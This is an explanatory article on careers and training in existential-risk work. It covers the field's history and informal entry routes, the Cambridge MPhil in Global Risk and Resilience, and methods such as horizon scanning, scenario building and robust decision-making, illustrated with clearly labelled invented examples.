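# Training for existential-risk work: master's degrees, doctorates and the careers that follow

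## What existential-risk work is and how people entered it before there was a degree

Existential-risk work aims to understand and reduce dangers that could end human history or permanently ruin its future, such as an engineered pandemic, an all-out nuclear war or an advanced AI system that nobody can control. Researchers, civil servants, engineers, grantmakers and administrators do it for a living in universities, think tanks, charities, governments and companies. For about twenty years, they came to it from other subjects because there was no degree in existential risk. Cambridge began teaching a one-year master's course in the field in October 2025.

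### Two kinds of catastrophe

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore includes outcomes in which humanity survives but loses nearly everything it might have become, such as a world dictatorship that never ends.

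"Global catastrophic risk" is the wider and vaguer term. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) say it commonly means a risk that a significant fraction of all people die, or that well-being drops significantly across the world. A 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković brought the term into use. According to Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, the editors suggested a rough threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage.

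A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would pass the editors' threshold for a global catastrophe if it killed ten million people. But Bostrom said a limited exchange of that kind would not be an existential risk, because humankind as a whole could recover from it. He did count an all-out war between the United States and Russia, because nobody can be sure humanity would survive it. Whether a risk counts as existential therefore depends partly on what experts can rule out, and they disagree about that.

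Usage also varies between institutions. The U.S. Code, under a 2022 act, defines existential risk as only the potential for human extinction, which excludes a permanent dictatorship. Baum (2015) explained that his institute uses "global catastrophic risk" for catastrophes that could do major permanent harm, which is close to what others call existential risk. A student comparing courses or job adverts learns more from the hazards listed than from the term in the title.

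### The first centres

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 under Bostrom, with three years of funding, to study big questions about civilisation with philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an account by one of its long-serving researchers. The institute closed in 2024.

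Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011, after meeting at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. GCRI is a nonprofit think tank and belongs to no university. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge in 2012. Its founders were the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (*Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, Physics Today, 2026).

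The literature grew along with the centres. Jehn and colleagues searched an open research database for documents that use either term and found about 10 from 2010 and more than 150 from 2023. The count includes some documents that mention the risks only in passing, and it misses a great deal of work on pandemics or nuclear war that uses neither term. The self-described field is small however it is counted, and a small group of authors wrote many of its articles. A newcomer could plausibly get to know most of the people who mattered, which shaped how people entered the field.

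### What people do all day

CSER's February 2020 report gives a fair picture of work in a research centre. In four months its staff published six peer-reviewed papers and six policy reports. For one paper they modelled the Western Roman Empire's army, territory and coinage with differential equations to find which policies might have prevented its decline. In another they argued that causing human extinction would wrong the dead, because their sacrifices for posterity would lose some of their worth. A third described a self-updating bibliography of the field, for which 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts and machine learning took over part of the sorting. Most weeks somebody presented unfinished work to the group.

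Policy advice means presenting research to people who can act on it. In January 2020 Catherine Rhodes of CSER spoke at a closed briefing for British members of parliament on why government departments struggle to coordinate against biological threats. Physics Today reports that, more recently, CSER researchers have worked inside government agencies and the centre has joined role-playing exercises with military leaders. Its director, S. M. Amadae, said the exercises help officers see how easily their own decisions can raise the risk of conflict.

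Technical AI safety is research on building and testing AI systems so that they do what people intend and stay under control. The daily work is mathematics, code and experiments. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do it in 2011 and 2012, when it was an unusual job. By the time the institute published its closing statement, leading AI companies and government agencies were working on questions that had once been a marginal topic in a single philosophy department.

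Biosecurity is protection against dangerous pathogens, natural or engineered. It draws on epidemiology, laboratory science, law and diplomacy. Specialists often hold horizon scans, where they meet to identify developments in biological engineering that deserve early attention. CSER held its second in October 2019, after presenting the first at the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Students at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory have studied how to detect a pandemic early by testing wastewater.

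Grantmakers decide which of these projects get money, and much of the job is asking other people questions. In the notes published as *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), two analysts from the charity evaluator GiveWell ask Baum how likely the various catastrophes are and which organisations work on several of them. GiveWell's overview of the cause listed its open questions, including whether a donor should fund work on one risk or work that applies to all of them. Its investigation so far, which it called "rather cursory", consisted mainly of conversations with Baum and Carl Shulman of the Oxford institute.

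Operations covers the hiring, budgets, events and office systems that keep an organisation running. *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists operations, management, research management, communications and administration among the skills that nonprofits in the field need. Employers often call people in such jobs generalists, but Baum uses the word to mean a person with expertise in several disciplines. Readers can easily confuse the two meanings in advice about who is in demand.

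### The informal route

People first entered the field with a degree in an established discipline, partly for institutional reasons. Sandberg recalls that some early appointments at Oxford had to satisfy panels that included outside faculty, and that the people hired had to produce work other academics could recognise. A candidate could meet these requirements with a conventional doctorate and conventional papers, but probably not with five years of private reading about human extinction.

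Staff therefore came from very different fields. CSER's new arrivals in 2020 included Lara Mani, a geoscientist whose doctorate involved video games that teach people about volcanic risk in the Eastern Caribbean, and Clarissa Rios Rojas, who had a doctorate in developmental molecular biology and had worked at a security-policy centre in Geneva. John Burden was finishing a computer science doctorate at York. CSER invited applicants from any relevant field of expertise or experience for a further round of posts.

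Baum sets out the reasoning in an essay for GCRI advising students. He writes that there is no "pre-GCR" equivalent to pre-law or pre-med at American universities, and that people can start from almost any background. He would rather help them adapt the path they are on than prescribe a new one. He trained as an engineer, took a doctorate in geography with a dissertation on climate policy, and then held a fellowship in environmental psychology. None of these is the main subject of his work now. He says the mix served him well but that he wouldn't recommend it to everyone.

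Baum recommends one or a few strong specialisms, plus the ability to work across the divide between engineering and natural science and policy, social science and the humanities. His example is a former teacher, John Kelmelis, an expert in remote sensing who moved to the US State Department. Colleagues there kept asking him about unrelated areas of science. When he protested that he lacked the expertise, they told him, more or less, that he was a scientist and could figure it out. Baum takes this as a sign of how few people in policy can handle technical material, and says he has met many others with similar stories.

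Baum tells graduate students that their first priority is to graduate. Side projects on catastrophic risk tempt students whose degree is in something else, and some feel a moral duty to drop their thesis for them. He thinks they will contribute more over a career if they finish the degree, and he encourages students who collaborate with GCRI to let that work slide when the degree needs the time. He also advises picking a large topic and then a small question inside it. For example, military artificial intelligence is too big a topic for a dissertation, but the question of how autonomous underwater drones affect anti-submarine warfare is about the right size.

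Degrees rarely covered existential risk itself, so students had to learn about it elsewhere. They worked through reading lists such as CSER's *Understanding Risk and Resilience*, which includes reports and podcasts, or joined reading groups, where a few students discuss a text each week. 80,000 Hours recommends self-study partly as a quick way for people to test whether the work suits them. Someone considering research, for example, can try writing up a factual question and see how it goes. 80,000 Hours also urges people to go to conferences and to write to organisations that aren't advertising vacancies, because its staff know many people who got unadvertised jobs.

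That made an informal mentor valuable. GCRI turned mentoring into a yearly programme, and its *Open Call for Advisees and Collaborators, September 2024* (2024) announced the sixth round. Anyone could apply, at any career stage and from any country, and taking part could mean a short exchange of emails or a real project. In an account that GCRI published, one participant describes getting Baum's view on whether to do a PhD, introductions to people who could answer questions Baum couldn't, and a joint research project. CSER offered something similar to visiting researchers. Amritha Jayanti, one of four who visited in the summer of 2019, wrote a report on autonomous weapons with a staff member and went on to a position at Harvard's Belfer Center.

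Most of the evidence on how well the informal route worked comes from the stories of people who succeeded through it. None of these accounts includes a count of the students who tried it and gave up, and Baum warns readers to seek other opinions and not to treat his as definitive. The route cost little beyond a degree the person might have taken anyway, and it left them with a profession to fall back on. But it favoured people who already knew whom to write to, and it relied on staff at very small organisations having time to spare. GCRI, for example, ended 2024 with the smallest team in its history.

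### The pipeline and how it fails

People who try to enlarge the field often describe entry as a pipeline, a series of stages with some people lost at each:

1. Interest: someone meets the subject through a book, a course or a student group.
2. Study: they take a relevant degree, or teach themselves alongside another one.
3. Fellowship: they spend some weeks or months on a supervised project, usually with a stipend.
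4. First job: an organisation hires them, often until a set date.
5. Lasting post: they find work that does not end when a grant does.

Many people skip a stage or take the stages out of order. Rios Rojas came to CSER from another career, and Shivam Patel, from India, did supervised research there as an undergraduate. The scheme is still useful for deciding where a new course would help.

In an invented example, 1,000 students become interested in existential-risk work, 200 go on to relevant study, 40 win fellowships, 20 get a first job and 8 reach a lasting post. If the number of study places doubles, 400 people train. The number of first jobs might then rise towards 40 if employers had been leaving posts empty for lack of good applicants. If employers only have money for 20 salaries, it stays at 20. They choose from a larger pool and may hire somewhat better people, but the 200 extra study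 places mostly lead to more rejections.

The pipeline can fail by training too few people. Baum's essay offers some support for this, describing a workforce so small relative to the number of problems that nobody can specialize very narrowly. More places on courses would help with that. The pipeline can also fail by training the wrong people. Baum reports that qualified research managers are often in short supply, and that many people who go into research have neither the skill nor the interest to manage it. Training more researchers of the same kind would not fill that gap, but changing whom courses admit or what they teach would help.

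Or the field may not have jobs for the people it trains, which no change of syllabus would fix. The Oxford institute began with funding for three years and a staff of four. The research posts CSER was filling in early 2020 depended on a grant that ran until August 2024. These failures can also occur together. An organisation may search for months for a manager while it turns away capable philosophers, and a total count of applicants and vacancies would show neither problem.

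## The Cambridge master's year: admission, teaching and marking

Cambridge's MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience adds places at the study stage of that pipeline. It is a master's degree that takes nine months full-time or 21 months part-time, and CSER runs it within the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. In its 2024 advert for the first lecturers, *Assistant Professor x 2 (Fixed Term)*, CSER described the course as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies, the interdisciplinary field that covers existential and global catastrophic risk.

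### Getting in

Applicants submit two pieces of written work, each between 1,500 and 3,000 words, and cannot substitute one longer piece. The University of Cambridge uses the samples to judge whether applicants can write at the standard the degree needs and whether they already know something about the issues. Ideally both samples would be academic writing on global risk, but admissions staff accept any subject because many applicants have no such work.

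Applicants write a statement of interest, around 600 words long, about their motives and preparation. It can mention a job that involved large-scale risk, an author they found provocative, or how the degree fits a longer plan. They also submit a research proposal of at most 500 words, including references, for one of the essays or the dissertation. The proposal isn't binding, but is meant to show that the applicant can choose a good question and plan how to answer it within the limits of the course. This is close to Baum's advice to find a small question inside a large topic. The other main requirements are two academic or professional referees, a transcript and a CV.

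A hypothetical applicant, Hana, studied civil engineering and then spent three years designing flood defences. She could send a university report on river modelling and a newer essay on dam failures. She proposes to study whether the hospitals in one English region could keep running through a month without grid electricity. She could make progress on that question in a few months, but not on one as broad as how civilisation might collapse.

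Hana can apply with a degree in any subject, but she has to show how it prepared her for the course. For the first intake, the University of Cambridge welcomed applicants from any discipline and set the academic standard at a good upper second, the second-highest class of British bachelor's degree. CSER's *Application Guide* for the same intake was stricter, requiring applicants to confirm that they held or expected a First and that their most recent degree included material directly related to global risk. Anyone who couldn't confirm both had about 200 words to explain why they were still suitable. Prospects' *Global Risk and Resilience*, a listing on a British graduate careers site, similarly welcomes all backgrounds, provided that applicants can show how their earlier study prepared them.

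The application requirements have eased since the first round, when each writing sample had to be between 2,500 and 5,000 words and both references had to be academic. The option of a reference from her employer helps Hana, because her professors may barely remember her after three years.

Applicants now have less time to apply. The first round stayed open until 30 April 2025 and the second until 5 March 2026. For the course that starts on 1 October 2027, applications close on 8 December 2026, almost ten months earlier. That is also the funding deadline, so people paying their own way no longer get extra months to decide. Most offers go out in February and March, and applicants on the reserve list may wait until the end of June.

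### Paying for it

Fees vary by course at Cambridge, and applicants can find the fee for theirs through the university's postgraduate admissions site. Global Risk and Resilience could cost several thousand pounds more or less than the two other Cambridge MPhils given here as a guide. University of Cambridge's *Fees and funding* lists £15,672 for home students and £43,296 for international students starting population health sciences in October 2026. *Course Fees*, from the Bennett School, Cambridge's school of public policy, lists tuition of £45,144 and living costs of £14,895, about £60,000 in total. An international student would be wise to plan for roughly that total until they have checked the fee for their own course.

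Most people without savings can therefore go only if they win a scholarship. One option is a Gates Cambridge scholarship, which pays for postgraduate study by people from outside the UK. Applicants living in the United States have an earlier deadline, 14 October for 2027 entry. Another option is a Commonwealth Shared Scholarship, which is for master's applicants from certain developing Commonwealth countries, according to the Cambridge Trust's *Commonwealth Shared Cambridge Scholarship*. The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission's *Commonwealth Shared Scholarships 2027 Eligible courses* lists the MPhil as one of eight eligible Cambridge courses, under the theme of resilience and response to crises.

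Applicants for a Commonwealth Shared Scholarship have to apply twice, once to the university and once through the Commonwealth Scholarship Commission's system. The university makes the first selection and the commission approves it. The commission's *Commonwealth Shared Scholarships* gives the closing time as 16:00 GMT on 8 December 2026, the same day as the course deadline. Candidates may apply to several courses and universities but can accept only one of these scholarships.

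### Hana's three terms

Hana gets in and starts in October, at the beginning of Michaelmas, the autumn term. Everyone takes two core modules, one on the fundamentals of the subject and one on its frontiers, with 24 hours of teaching in total. CSER described the first year's versions in *Seeking supervisors for the new MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience*, a call that C2D3, a Cambridge data-science centre, circulated in 2025. The first module surveyed risk and resilience across different parts of the world and across the United Nations' development goals. The second was thematic, with sessions on gender, the environment, inequality and health. The syllabus is wider than a newcomer might expect from a centre with "existential risk" in its name.

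She also picks at least four electives, which vary from year to year with the interests of the staff. The first year's list covered health protection, biosecurity, governance and policy, disaster risk, nuclear security and AI. Hana chooses disaster risk because she knows something about it, and adds nuclear security, biosecurity and AI because they are new to her. Each elective lasts six hours, which is enough for her to learn what nuclear specialists argue about and what she should read next, but not enough for her to be able to check their calculations.

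Hana needs a question for her first essay early in the term. The course leaders allocate supervisors by comparing each student's question with the expertise available, so a vague question makes for a poor match. She decides to write about why some past blackouts spread to water and telephone networks and others did not. She has two hours of supervision for the essay, and might spend one narrowing the question and the other on a draft. She does the rest of the work alone.

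In Lent, the term after Christmas, she gets two more hours for a second essay, this time on whether emergency planners consider the food shortages that could follow a nuclear war. She also has to think about her dissertation, since supervision for it can start that term. During the year she also takes eight hours of classes in futures methods, structured ways of thinking about several possible futures.

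Hana presents her unfinished dissertation to the other students at a work-in-progress seminar in Lent or Easter, the summer term. The course regulations allow her up to 20 minutes. A classmate who once worked in a hospital might point out that the generators matter less than the fuel deliveries, early enough for Hana to change her plan. She gets six hours of dissertation supervision in total. She spends most of her last term reading, interviewing people and writing.

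The University of Cambridge promises each student 48 hours in core modules and electives, eight in futures methods and ten of individual supervision. Excluding student-led seminars, that is 66 hours over nine months, or less than two working weeks. Cambridge also encourages students to attend CSER's research seminars, reading groups and conferences. These are unmarked, but someone who wants to work in such a small field could gain a great deal from them, and people on the informal route had to write to strangers to get the same access.

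### Where the marks are

The dissertation of up to 12,000 words counts for half of the final mark. Each of the two 5,000-word essays counts for 20%, and the 2,500-word essay on futures methods for 5%. The remaining 5% is for the quality of the presentation. There is no written exam, but examiners can question students in person about any of their work.

So 90% of Hana's final mark depends on three pieces of research that she plans and writes largely by herself. Raising her methods essay from 60 to 80, which would take a lot of effort, would add one point to her final mark. Raising her dissertation from 60 to 62 would add the same. Per word, the methods essay counts for half as much as either research essay.

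Students who can find a manageable question, read widely without much help and write long academic prose will do well under this scheme. History and philosophy graduates have had years of practice at this, and Hana has had less. She is probably better than they are at calculating how long a generator will run on a full tank, but she will earn marks for that only if she uses it in an argument. The course therefore favours some disciplines more than its admissions policy does, which may be why admissions staff want two writing samples even from people who have never written about risk.

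The marking also does little to test breadth. Hana attends four electives, but her essays may draw on the core modules, the electives or both, so she could get a high mark without writing anything about AI or biosecurity. She would still have heard the lectures and met the people, but an employer who sees the degree on her CV can't assume that she knows much about pandemics, and would do better to ask what her dissertation was about.

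The 2024 regulations count appendices towards the 12,000-word limit, but the current course listing excludes them. Hana has several pages of data on hospital fuel stocks, so she should ask which rule applies before deciding where to put them.

### From existential risk to global risk

Much of the course has changed since Cambridge approved it, but the two essays, the dissertation and the ten hours of supervision have stayed. CSER's *Course Content* set out the first published design, and the Cambridge University Reporter's *Regulations for Examinations* (2024) fixed the assessed work for students starting from October 2025.

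| | First published design | Present design |
|---|---|---|
| First core module | A Transdisciplinary Introduction to Existential Risk Studies | Fundamentals of Global Risk and Resilience |
| Second core module | An Interdisciplinary Survey of Risk Drivers, Multipliers, and Mitigation Challenges | Frontiers in Global Risk and Resilience |
| Electives | At least two | At least four |
| Futures work | A participatory exercise on one aspect of global risk | An eight-hour module on futures methods |
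| Writing on futures work | Portfolio of contributions and reflections, up to 2,500 words | Essay of 2,500 words |

The extra electives make the course broader. Hana could have stayed close to floods and blackouts with only two, but taking four pushes her into subjects she has never studied. In the first design of the futures work, students took part in a group exercise, which CSER planned to run over two terms in the first year, and each then wrote about what they had contributed and learned. The present essay is an ordinary individual assignment attached to a short module. Students may well still work together in class, but the essay no longer has to be about what they did in a group.

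The University of Cambridge changed its name for the field after the degree's first intake. Its listing for October 2026 entry still promised a rigorous understanding of "the emerging transdisciplinary field of Existential Risk Studies". The listing for October 2027 entry calls the field "global risk studies", which includes the study of global, catastrophic and existential risk. The degree's title, which does not contain the word "existential", has not changed since Cambridge approved it.

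Some of the older promises were also more specific. CSER originally said that graduates would be expert in named techniques, such as horizon scanning and building scenarios, and would engage critically with the history and sociology of the field. Under the current outcomes, graduates can apply methods developed in global risk studies or neighbouring fields. Existential risk still appears in the aims and in what students should know by the end, but an applicant who reads only the module titles could miss it.

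Cambridge's course listings give no reason for any of this, but the university has a regular process for revising the course. *Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*, a University of Cambridge job advert from summer 2026, includes among the duties taking part in quality reviews and developing content, teaching and assessment in response. The present design is therefore a good guide to the year for anyone applying for 2027, but it may change.

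### The first students

Little is public about the people who started in October 2025. Cambridge called the MPhil "popular" in a job advert that closed in February 2026, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, but didn't say how many people had applied or enrolled. Without those numbers, an outsider can't work out how hard it is to get in. The earlier closing dates could equally mean that the course was filling up or that staff wanted to compare all the applicants at once.

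The best-documented student is Pranav Ganta, who won a Gates Cambridge scholarship to join the first intake. Gates Cambridge's *Taking a wider lens on risk* (2025) profiled him six months before the course began. He grew up in Midland-Odessa, Texas, and his family comes from Hyderabad, India. He watched the Covid pandemic overwhelm both places in very different ways, and concluded that the danger depends on social, legal and political structures as well as the virus.

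Ganta studied neuroscience at Harvard and took a master's in chemical biology alongside it. For his thesis he helped engineer a herpes virus to attack brain tumours. He had also worked for a group in the US Congress on rules for brain-machine interfaces, and at Pfizer on how regulators approve medical devices that use machine learning. At Cambridge he planned to study cyberbiosecurity, the protection of biological data and the computer systems that hold it. An attacker could, for example, alter an outbreak-surveillance database to hide an epidemic or fake one.

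He said he chose the course because it brought together conversations he had found happening separately elsewhere. That explains its appeal well, but he said it before he had attended a class, so it isn't evidence of how good the teaching was. He is also unlikely to be typical, because he arrived with a master's degree and experience of policy work in several countries, and will probably have a successful career with or without an MPhil.

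The nine-month course ended for the first full-time students around the start of July 2026. Anyone who started part-time on the same day has until the summer of 2027. By December 2026 the full-time students had spent only about five months looking for work or starting a doctorate, which is too little time to judge what the degree did for them.

### Researchers and partners

According to CSER's *About the Mphil*, the course was meant to train future researchers in the methods of existential risk studies and to produce "well-informed partners in relevant positions across policy and industry" who would help to reduce global risk. Both are forms of field-building, meaning work that enlarges or strengthens a field. When it was looking for supervisors, the centre similarly said that it wanted alumni to go into research and decision-making roles in several sectors.

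A future researcher and a future civil servant could share much of this year. Both have to judge claims about events that have never happened, and both need to know which experts to ask. Students can also tailor the course to a career through their choice of topics. Hana's dissertation on hospitals might interest a health ministry, and with a little more theory it might be the start of a PhD. Students can apply to continue to a doctorate at Cambridge. The part-time option suits those preparing for work outside research, since an official or an engineer could perhaps keep a job while taking the degree.

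But researchers and officials need different things from the remaining hours. A researcher needs to become very good at a method, and eight hours of futures classes plus a few hours in each elective will not achieve that. An official needs to explain a problem in two pages to a minister who has ten minutes, and to get agreement from reluctant departments. Cambridge says that graduates will be able to translate knowledge between academic, policy and industry settings, yet the assessed work includes no policy brief or placement. The closest assessment is a 20-minute presentation worth 5%.

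The teaching suits future partners better because it is broad and assumes no particular discipline, while the marking suits future researchers because nearly all the marks are for independent academic writing. Examiners could bring the two closer together without lengthening the course, for example by letting students replace one essay with a policy report. But future researchers would then have classmates doing quite different work, and supervisors would need a wider range of skills.

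As the course stands, it can probably serve both purposes for people who arrive with a specialism. Baum advised combining a strong specialism with the ability to work across disciplines, and nine months at Cambridge can teach a fair amount of that ability. Hana already has engineering, and Ganta had biology and some experience of regulation. A 21-year-old with a general degree and no specialism would learn a lot in the year but would still have to acquire one afterwards, in a doctorate or a job.

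## The concepts and methods students learn

Hana already knows how a flood barrier fails, and at Cambridge she learns to ask what else fails with it. The university organises the core modules around risk drivers, risk multipliers and opportunities for mitigation. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded a CSER project to build a "science of global risk", supports studying such different dangers together because they will not emerge in isolation.

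### Drivers, multipliers and mitigation

A risk driver is a process, event or technology that makes a catastrophe more likely. CSER's first outline of the course named five areas to study: AI, biosecurity, environmental change, global natural catastrophes and nuclear security. A risk multiplier makes the harm from a catastrophe larger or helps it spread. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) lists the erosion of trust and cooperation as one feature that lets a hazard escalate. Mitigation is anything people do to lower the chance of a catastrophe or the harm it causes.

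In a hypothetical case, a country imports all its grain and has a reserve that can cover a 15% shortfall. A drought abroad cuts the harvest by 10%. The same year, a pandemic keeps so many dockers and lorry drivers at home that 10% of the grain shipped spoils on the way. Either event alone would cause a 10% shortfall, which the reserve could cover. Together they leave the country with 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of its usual grain, a 19% shortfall, so it still lacks 4% of its normal supply after using up the reserve.

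The pandemic is a driver of deaths from disease and a multiplier of the food shock. The food shock also multiplies the pandemic, because hungry people go out to look for work and food when they should stay home. So whether a student labels a danger a driver or a multiplier depends on which harm she is trying to explain.

Disaster researchers divide risk more finely, into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes a version by three legal scholars at Copenhagen, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas. The hazard is what strikes, such as a huge volcanic eruption. The vulnerability is the weakness that lets the hazard kill people, such as farming that fails everywhere at once. The exposure is the link between the two, in this case the worldwide loss of sunlight. In the grain example, the drought and the virus are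 hazards, dependence on imports is a vulnerability, and the shipping route is the exposure.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that researchers should also assess responses to a risk, because attempts to reduce it can do harm. Suppose exporting countries panic and hold back another tenth of their grain. The importer now receives about 73% of its usual supply, and the shortfall its reserve can't cover triples from 4% to 12%. Cremer and Kemp's own example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying might do little direct harm, but if a war stopped it for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly.

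Each part of the case suggests a different kind of mitigation. Beard and Torres describe a scheme by three other researchers that divides mitigation into prevention, response and resilience. Here, prevention would mean stopping the outbreak at its source. Response might mean detecting it early and keeping the ports staffed, and resilience might mean a larger reserve or a wider range of crops. Liu, Lauta and Maas warn that a country that removes one hazard may feel safer than it is, because a smaller shock could still break a fragile system.

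### A horizon scan from start to finish

Hana could have worked out the grain case alone, but only because somebody had already thought of it. Specialists hold horizon scans to find cases nobody has thought of yet, using their knowledge to produce a short list of issues. Structured expert elicitation is the set of rules for collecting and combining their judgements, so that the loudest person in the room doesn't decide the result.

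*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), CSER's second scan of bioengineering, drew on 38 participants from six continents. About 60% were natural scientists and the rest came from the humanities and social sciences. The organisers used the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"). They asked each participant for two to five narrow issues that were novel, plausible and high-impact, such as a coming change in the rules on genetically modified organisms rather than "gain of function" research in general. After merging duplicates, they had 83 issues.

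Everyone then had about three weeks to score the list in private. They gave each issue a number from 0 to 1,000 for its plausibility, novelty and impact combined, and could not use the same number twice. They also recorded whether they had heard of each issue before. The organisers converted each score to a z-score by subtracting that person's average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that person's scores varied. They averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept the top 41.

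The invented example below shows why they didn't simply average the raw numbers. Three experts score three issues, and their z-scores are in brackets.

| Issue | Virologist | Port engineer | Agronomist | Average score | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livestock vaccine shortage | 900 (+1) | 480 (−1) | 690 (−1) | 690 | −0.33 |
| New grain fungus | 500 (0) | 500 (0) | 710 (+1) | 570 | +0.33 |
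| Port software failure | 100 (−1) | 520 (+1) | 700 (0) | 440 | 0 |

The vaccine shortage ranks first by a wide margin on the raw averages, although two of the three experts put it last. The virologist uses the whole scale and the others use only a small part of it, so the virologist's scores largely determine the result. Z-scores give all three experts equal weight and put the grain fungus first, but they also discard information about how large each expert thinks the differences are. The virologist may really believe that the vaccine shortage matters far more than anything else, and the agronomist may think the three risks matter about equally.

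The second round was a workshop in Cambridge with 25 of the original 38 participants. The organisers had assigned at least two "cynics" to research each issue beforehand. The group discussed each issue for about ten minutes, and whoever had proposed it kept quiet until three others had spoken. Then everyone scored it again, anonymously and without having to agree. The 20 issues with the highest average z-scores made the final list, which the organisers grouped by when each was likely to matter and deliberately did not rank.

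| Within 5 years | In 5 to 10 years | After more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced laboratory work | Gene drives in agriculture | Materials made from plants and microbes |
| Crops for changing climates | Brain probes that add new senses | Plants that emit chemical signals to protect crops |
| Designing proteins by function | Local drug development and manufacture | Malicious use of advanced neurochemistry |
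| Philanthropists' influence on bioscience | Engineered viruses that kill bacteria | Better carbon capture by engineered organisms |
| Government use of DNA databases | Human genomics combined with new computing | Replacement organs from pigs |
| | Engineered microbes in agriculture | Rules for cognitive enhancement |
| | Plants that clean polluted soil | |
| | Edible vaccines grown in plants | |
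| | Personalised medicine, such as cell therapies | |

The ranking changed a great deal after the discussion. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 after the first round. Such changes can happen easily. In the invented example, if the agronomist hears a good argument and rescores the three issues 710, 700 and 690 in the order of the table, the vaccine shortage jumps from last place to first. Kemp and colleagues take the reshuffle as a sign that deliberation worked, but some of it could also have happened because a third of the group was absent, including the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia.

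The organisers also secretly asked four participants to act as devil's advocates, two by proposing more speculative issues at the start and two by arguing against the prevailing view at the workshop. The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the shortlist and four the final 20. Two ordinary participants would together have got about one issue onto the final list. This result is promising, but two people are a very small sample.

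The scan was less successful at finding surprises. On average, 69% of participants had already heard of each issue on the final list, compared with 71% for the shortlist. Few of the issues look like potential global catastrophes, and Kemp and colleagues suggest that a later scan could focus on issues that do. They also admit that the results reflect whoever took part, and that too few participants came from industry, government and local communities. A list like this can still be useful to officials. CSER presented its previous bioengineering scan to scientific advisers at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2018.

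### Scenarios and the people who build them

A scenario is a description of one way the future might go, detailed enough for people to ask what they would do in it. Students usually start with a question and a list of drivers, the factors that could shape the outcome. In a common version of the method, they pick the two most important uncertainties. For a grain importer planning for an outbreak, these might be whether the outbreak is mild or severe and whether exporters keep trading. Combining the possibilities gives four futures. The students write a short account of each, check that its events could plausibly follow from one another, and look for problems that appear in more than one.

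The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024) built scenarios from signs of change in its regular horizon scans and used them to identify 40 risks in ten clusters. It then assessed the risks' scope and severity through a Delphi survey, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds. The experts rated three risks as potentially existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and "loss of power by humans".

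Scenario builders are easily swayed by a good story. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, because more things have to happen as described. Beard and Torres quote Bostrom's warning about a "good-story bias", which leads people to dismiss boring possibilities as far-fetched. CSER originally wanted students to build scenarios that were "plausible, useful, and engaging", but making a scenario more engaging can make it less plausible.

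Participatory foresight brings in people who would have to live with the consequences. They contribute their experience and can help change the question being asked. A facilitator might give a nurse, a baker, a lorry driver and a council official the four grain futures and ask what each would do in the first week. They compare answers, revise the scenarios and suggest policies. The lorry driver might point out a problem that a group of specialists could easily miss, that one enormous grain store is little use when nobody can drive, and propose smaller stores in many towns.

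The method can fail at the invitation stage, because people who have time for a day-long workshop differ from those who don't. CSER's scan lost its participants from three countries when the work moved from a score sheet to a meeting in Cambridge. A facilitator who chooses the question also shapes much of the outcome. The results are hard to combine, and a student may finish with twenty thoughtful suggestions and no principled way to choose between them.

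### Choosing for several futures at once

Robust decision-making, as CSER's original learning outcomes called it, means looking for an option that is acceptable in every future, even if it is the best in none. The analyst starts with a list of options, a set of possible futures and a minimum standard. They estimate how each option performs in each future, reject those that fall below the standard in any future, and identify where the remaining options are weakest. The result is a shortlist and a description of the conditions in which each option would fail.

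Suppose the grain importer wants to keep at least 70% of its normal food supply whatever happens. The invented figures below show the percentage it would keep under three policies that cost the same.

| Policy | Mild outbreak, open trade | Mild outbreak, closed trade | Severe outbreak, open trade | Severe outbreak, closed trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy more abroad | 100 | 60 | 85 | 40 |
| One large store | 95 | 90 | 65 | 60 |
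| Small stores in many towns | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Only the small stores pass in all four futures. An analyst who used expected value, the average result with each future weighted by its probability, would choose differently. If the four futures have probabilities of 70%, 10%, 15% and 5%, buying abroad scores 90.75, the large store 88.25 and the small stores 86.5. The small stores, the robust choice, come last because the analyst is nearly certain that trade will stay open. They are a better choice for someone who doesn't trust those probabilities or who considers a year at 40% unacceptable.

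The result depends heavily on the minimum standard. At 75%, none of the three policies passes, and students would have to devise a fourth. The method also covers only the futures in the table. If a cyberattack stopped every bakery, for example, the small stores might be full of grain that nobody could turn into bread.

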